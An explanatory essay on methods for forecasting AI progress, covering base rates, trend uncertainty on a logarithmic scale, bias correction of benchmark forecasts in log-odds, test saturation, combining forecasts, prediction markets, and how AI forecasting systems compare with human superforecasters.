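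On most subjects, base rates deserve a lot of weight. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the usual winning strategy as deriving a base rate from history and adjusting it slightly for the present case. Among the prize winners in a Metaculus contest for forecasting bots in autumn 2025, 40% of the top 15 said their bots calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the lower half. That is only a correlation. Forecasters who relied on history have also repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, so base rates deserve less weight on those questions.

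Forecasters also have to decide which trend to use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts made since early 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Todd often set forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends, which was too low because the fast trend continued. Cotra's median for 2026 also gave too much weight to the slower period.

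It would be hindsight to conclude that the faster trend is always right, but the midpoint between the two trends describes a future that neither predicts. From a time horizon of 5 hours, a year of doubling every seven months leads to 16 hours, and a year of doubling every four months leads to 40. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 26 hours. If the forecaster thinks one trend or the other will hold, it is better to give each outcome a probability than to forecast the midpoint.

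### Why the range spreads on a logarithmic scale

For a quantity that doubles every d months, the forecast is a straight line in logarithms:

log₂(horizon after t months) = log₂(H) + t / d

If an AI agent's time horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, it reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Uncertainty about H widens the forecast by the same factor at every date. Uncertainty about d widens it more over time, because the uncertainty in the number of doublings, t/d, grows in proportion to t. Each extra doubling of uncertainty doubles the ratio between the high and low forecasts in hours.

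The first row of the table shows 80% intervals for a forecaster who starts from 5 hours and is 80% sure that the doubling time is between 3.5 and 7 months. The second row adds uncertainty about the starting point, using METR's confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Its intervals combine the two uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squared widths in doublings, which assumes that the two errors are independent.

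| What is uncertain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 16 to 54 hours | 54 to 580 hours | 180 to 6,200 hours |
| Doubling time and starting point | 14 to 63 hours | 50 to 630 hours | 170 to 6,600 hours |

Measuring today's agents better would noticeably narrow a one-year forecast but would barely help a three-year one. The intervals are also lopsided when expressed in hours. The middle of the first one-year range is about 30 hours, 14 above the bottom and 24 below the top, although both distances are the same number of doublings. Writing the range as "30 hours, plus or minus 14" therefore leaves out many of the outcomes where progress is faster.

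Todd made a related mistake with test scores. He did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. People who saw FrontierMath scores rise by two points could easily take that for slow progress.

Stating a range lets others check whether a forecaster is overconfident, as the AI Digest participants were about revenue and public opinion. Of the five results that Todd forecast for the expert panel, three fell inside the intervals, and the other two showed faster progress than forecast. Five results are too few to judge calibration, but two misses in the same direction are a reason to raise the upper end of the next interval.

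### Checking a forecast before it comes due

A checkpoint is a date on which the forecaster compares events with what each trend predicted. AI Digest did this in its May update on the 2025 survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, which compared the scores so far with the participants' forecasts.

An early checkpoint should usually change a forecast only a little. Suppose a forecaster thinks seven-month and four-month doubling times are equally likely, and that measured horizons are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the measurement after six months exactly matches the four-month trend, the odds in favour of that trend rise only to about three to two. The same match after a year would raise the odds to more than five to one, because the two trends' predictions would be much further apart by then.

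People often react more strongly than this to a single piece of news. Participants who forecast FrontierMath scores after OpenAI announced o3 overestimated them by about 10 points. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gives an example from finance. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and they were right. This is one example chosen by an interested party, but it illustrates why forecasters should decide in advance which evidence will count.

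### Correcting next year's forecast with last year's errors

Four of the tests in the 2025 survey gave scores as percentages, so a forecaster can use them to estimate a correction. The best scale for this is log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, because it prevents a correction from pushing a forecast above 100% and gives a percentage point gained near the top of a test more weight than one in the middle.

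| Test | Median forecast (log-odds) | Result (log-odds) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.49 | 1.52 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 0.41 | 0.97 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | −0.41 | −0.38 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.99 | 1.44 | −0.55 |

The average miss is +0.27, so the crowd was slightly too cautious, and the standard deviation is 0.68. Suppose the crowd's median for some test next year is 70%:

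1. In log-odds, 70% is 0.85.
2. Adding the average miss gives 1.12, which converts back to about 75%.
3. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. Here that is 0.87 either way, from 0.24 to 1.99.
4. Converting back gives an 80% interval of roughly 56% to 88%.

This interval is too narrow, because four misses give only rough estimates of the average and the spread. If the misses were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.34, which is larger than the correction, so the crowd may have had no consistent bias. Using the t-distribution, which accounts for the small sample, widens the interval to about 47% to 91%.

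The misses are probably not independent either, because scores on these tests tend to rise together. A strong new model that lifts all four results by the same amount changes the average miss but not the spread between the tests, so the 0.68 leaves out surprises that affect every test in a year. If half of the variation in the errors is shared in this way, the 80% interval becomes roughly 39% to 94%, even before allowing for the small sample.

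Different groups of forecasters can share errors too. As the AI Futures Project noted, the AI 2027 scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, as was the survey's. Including the scenario in the list would therefore add much less evidence than a fifth independent miss would.

A correction that fits one set of forecasts can fail on another. In an earlier contest, the Hypermind forecasts for June 2022 were too low by an average of 0.58 in log-odds, mostly because of MATH. Adding 0.58 to the 2025 survey's forecasts, which came from a different group of people, would have changed them from too low by an average of 0.27 to too high by 0.31, which is no improvement. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project did worst on RE-Bench, where they had expected too much, so raising their forecasts for that test would have increased their error.

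With so little data, a forecaster might apply half the correction, which moves 70% to 73%, and use the wider interval. Larger records justify more confidence. Platt scaling, which shifts and stretches forecasts in log-odds to fit past outcomes, improved the Brier scores of bots in Metaculus contests by 0.016 on yes/no questions. The crowd's large underestimate of revenue should not affect corrections for tests, since errors on one target are weak evidence of errors on another.

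### When a test runs out of room

Scores near the top of a test are hard to interpret because the highest achievable score may be below 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems are flawed, and found that only 87% had been solved by any model it had run. If the highest achievable score is 92.5%, the log-odds should be calculated relative to that score instead of 100%. The miss on this test then grows from −0.55 to −1.03, and the average correction falls from 0.27 to 0.15. Forecasters should therefore look for a test's highest achievable score before predicting results. Some participants forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average that Epoch AI calculated was possible.

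AI can also approach the maximum score on a test sooner than forecasters expect. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. A question about the score in 2028 would now be nearly useless, because almost any forecast close to 100% would look accurate.

Forecasters can ask when a score will pass a threshold instead of how high it will be on a given date. They can also write a test's measurement limit into the resolution criterion, for example by letting a time-horizon question resolve as "above 16 hours" if METR can't measure further. Forecasters who switch to a harder test should have scores for several models on both versions so that they can join the old trend to the new one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks, so comparing it with older figures would have made the change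 look like progress. An index that combines many tests, such as Epoch AI's, stays useful longer because its hardest parts still distinguish between models after scores on the easy ones reach their maximum.

### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to improve a forecast is to combine it with other people's, because some of the errors cancel out. This happened in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

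Adding forecasters to a team can make its forecasts less accurate. Metaculus tested teams of different sizes in its spring 2026 contest for forecasting bots. It scored them against a team of ten professional forecasters, with zero meaning equal accuracy and negative scores meaning the bots did worse. The best single bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because they included weaker bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots in the summer contest scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08.

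Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu report growing evidence in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so past scores are a sound basis for choosing forecasters. For forecasts about agents, those scores should come from similar questions, because the same people's accuracy differed so much between test results and revenue.

Averaging the endpoints of forecasters' intervals can produce a range that nobody believes in. If one person expects a time horizon of 10 to 20 hours and another expects 50 to 100, the average interval is 30 to 60 hours. Metaculus instead averages the whole distributions on numeric questions, which keeps both possibilities and shows the disagreement as a wider spread.

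### Prediction markets

Prediction markets combine forecasts through trade. People buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Traders can act on news immediately, and they lose money if they are wrong.

ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows systems the market price on some questions before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it. With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 forecasters would seem to beat the market by luck alone, so Dominus required much stronger evidence than usual.

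Prediction markets may add little to simple methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which they beat basic statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box-office revenue. But the post argues that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, so even a large advance in forecasting looks small. In the sports data, switching from the model to the market improved accuracy half as much as learning which teams were playing and how good they were.

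For planning around agents, the bigger limitation of prediction markets is coverage. Astral Codex Ten complains that they offer only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people game the resolution criteria. Markets also handle conditional questions poorly, such as whether a company would cut staff if agents reached some level of reliability, because they refund traders when the condition isn't met. If an active market covers the exact question, its price is a good starting point, and a forecaster should depart from it only for a specific reason.

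### How AI forecasters compare with superforecasters

AI systems can now provide forecasts on questions that no market covers. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from regular data such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In late 2025, superforecasters led the best AI system by 0.017 on the Brier score, a gap of about a year's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and predicted that AI would catch up on data questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November. The 95% interval for the overall date was January 2026 to November 2027.

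AI caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than predicted. It matched them on data questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July. A system from Cassi AI also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Overall, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which is a weaker standard than an equal score. If xAI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between them would still appear about 15% of the time.

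Good Judgment raised several objections. The human forecasts date from July 2024 and cover different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, an adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have shown that teams do better. Many of the market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, reward looking up data more than judgement. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

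Superforecasters made similar points in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, a system would eventually pass the human score by chance. These are good reasons to distrust a narrow lead. Because Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, it is also worth looking for a test without the same flaws.

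Metaculus's contests allow a fairer comparison, because professionals and bots answer the same new questions at the same time and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Against the professionals, the bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) and −0.26 that summer. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in earlier contests, but the two latest show no clear lead. Wilson still found that the top four individual forecasters that summer were human. All the questions resolve within months, so the contests show little about forecasts two or three years ahead.

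Bots have done well against the wider public too. In September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck can decide a single contest, but some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but in August he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that it was now close. He has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

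### Whether the skill extends to questions about AI

General forecasting skill seems to carry over poorly to questions about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Todd's review, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

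Forecasters' surprises since 2022 may share one cause. Advances in AI tend to come together, so a single period of unexpectedly fast progress could have surprised even calibrated forecasters several times. If so, forecasters should keep their methods and expect fewer surprises. Alternatively, base rates may work badly in a field where the trend in computing power is a better predictor than history. Both explanations fit the errors so far, but they imply different errors in future, so scoring AI questions separately from other questions would help to decide between them.

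Users can't easily fix the problem with instructions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that if you ask an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the implications. About a year ago, the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. For now, an AI forecaster is most useful for finding base rates, checking current values and spotting gaps in a resolution criterion, while the human forecaster chooses the trend and corrects for past errors on AI questions.
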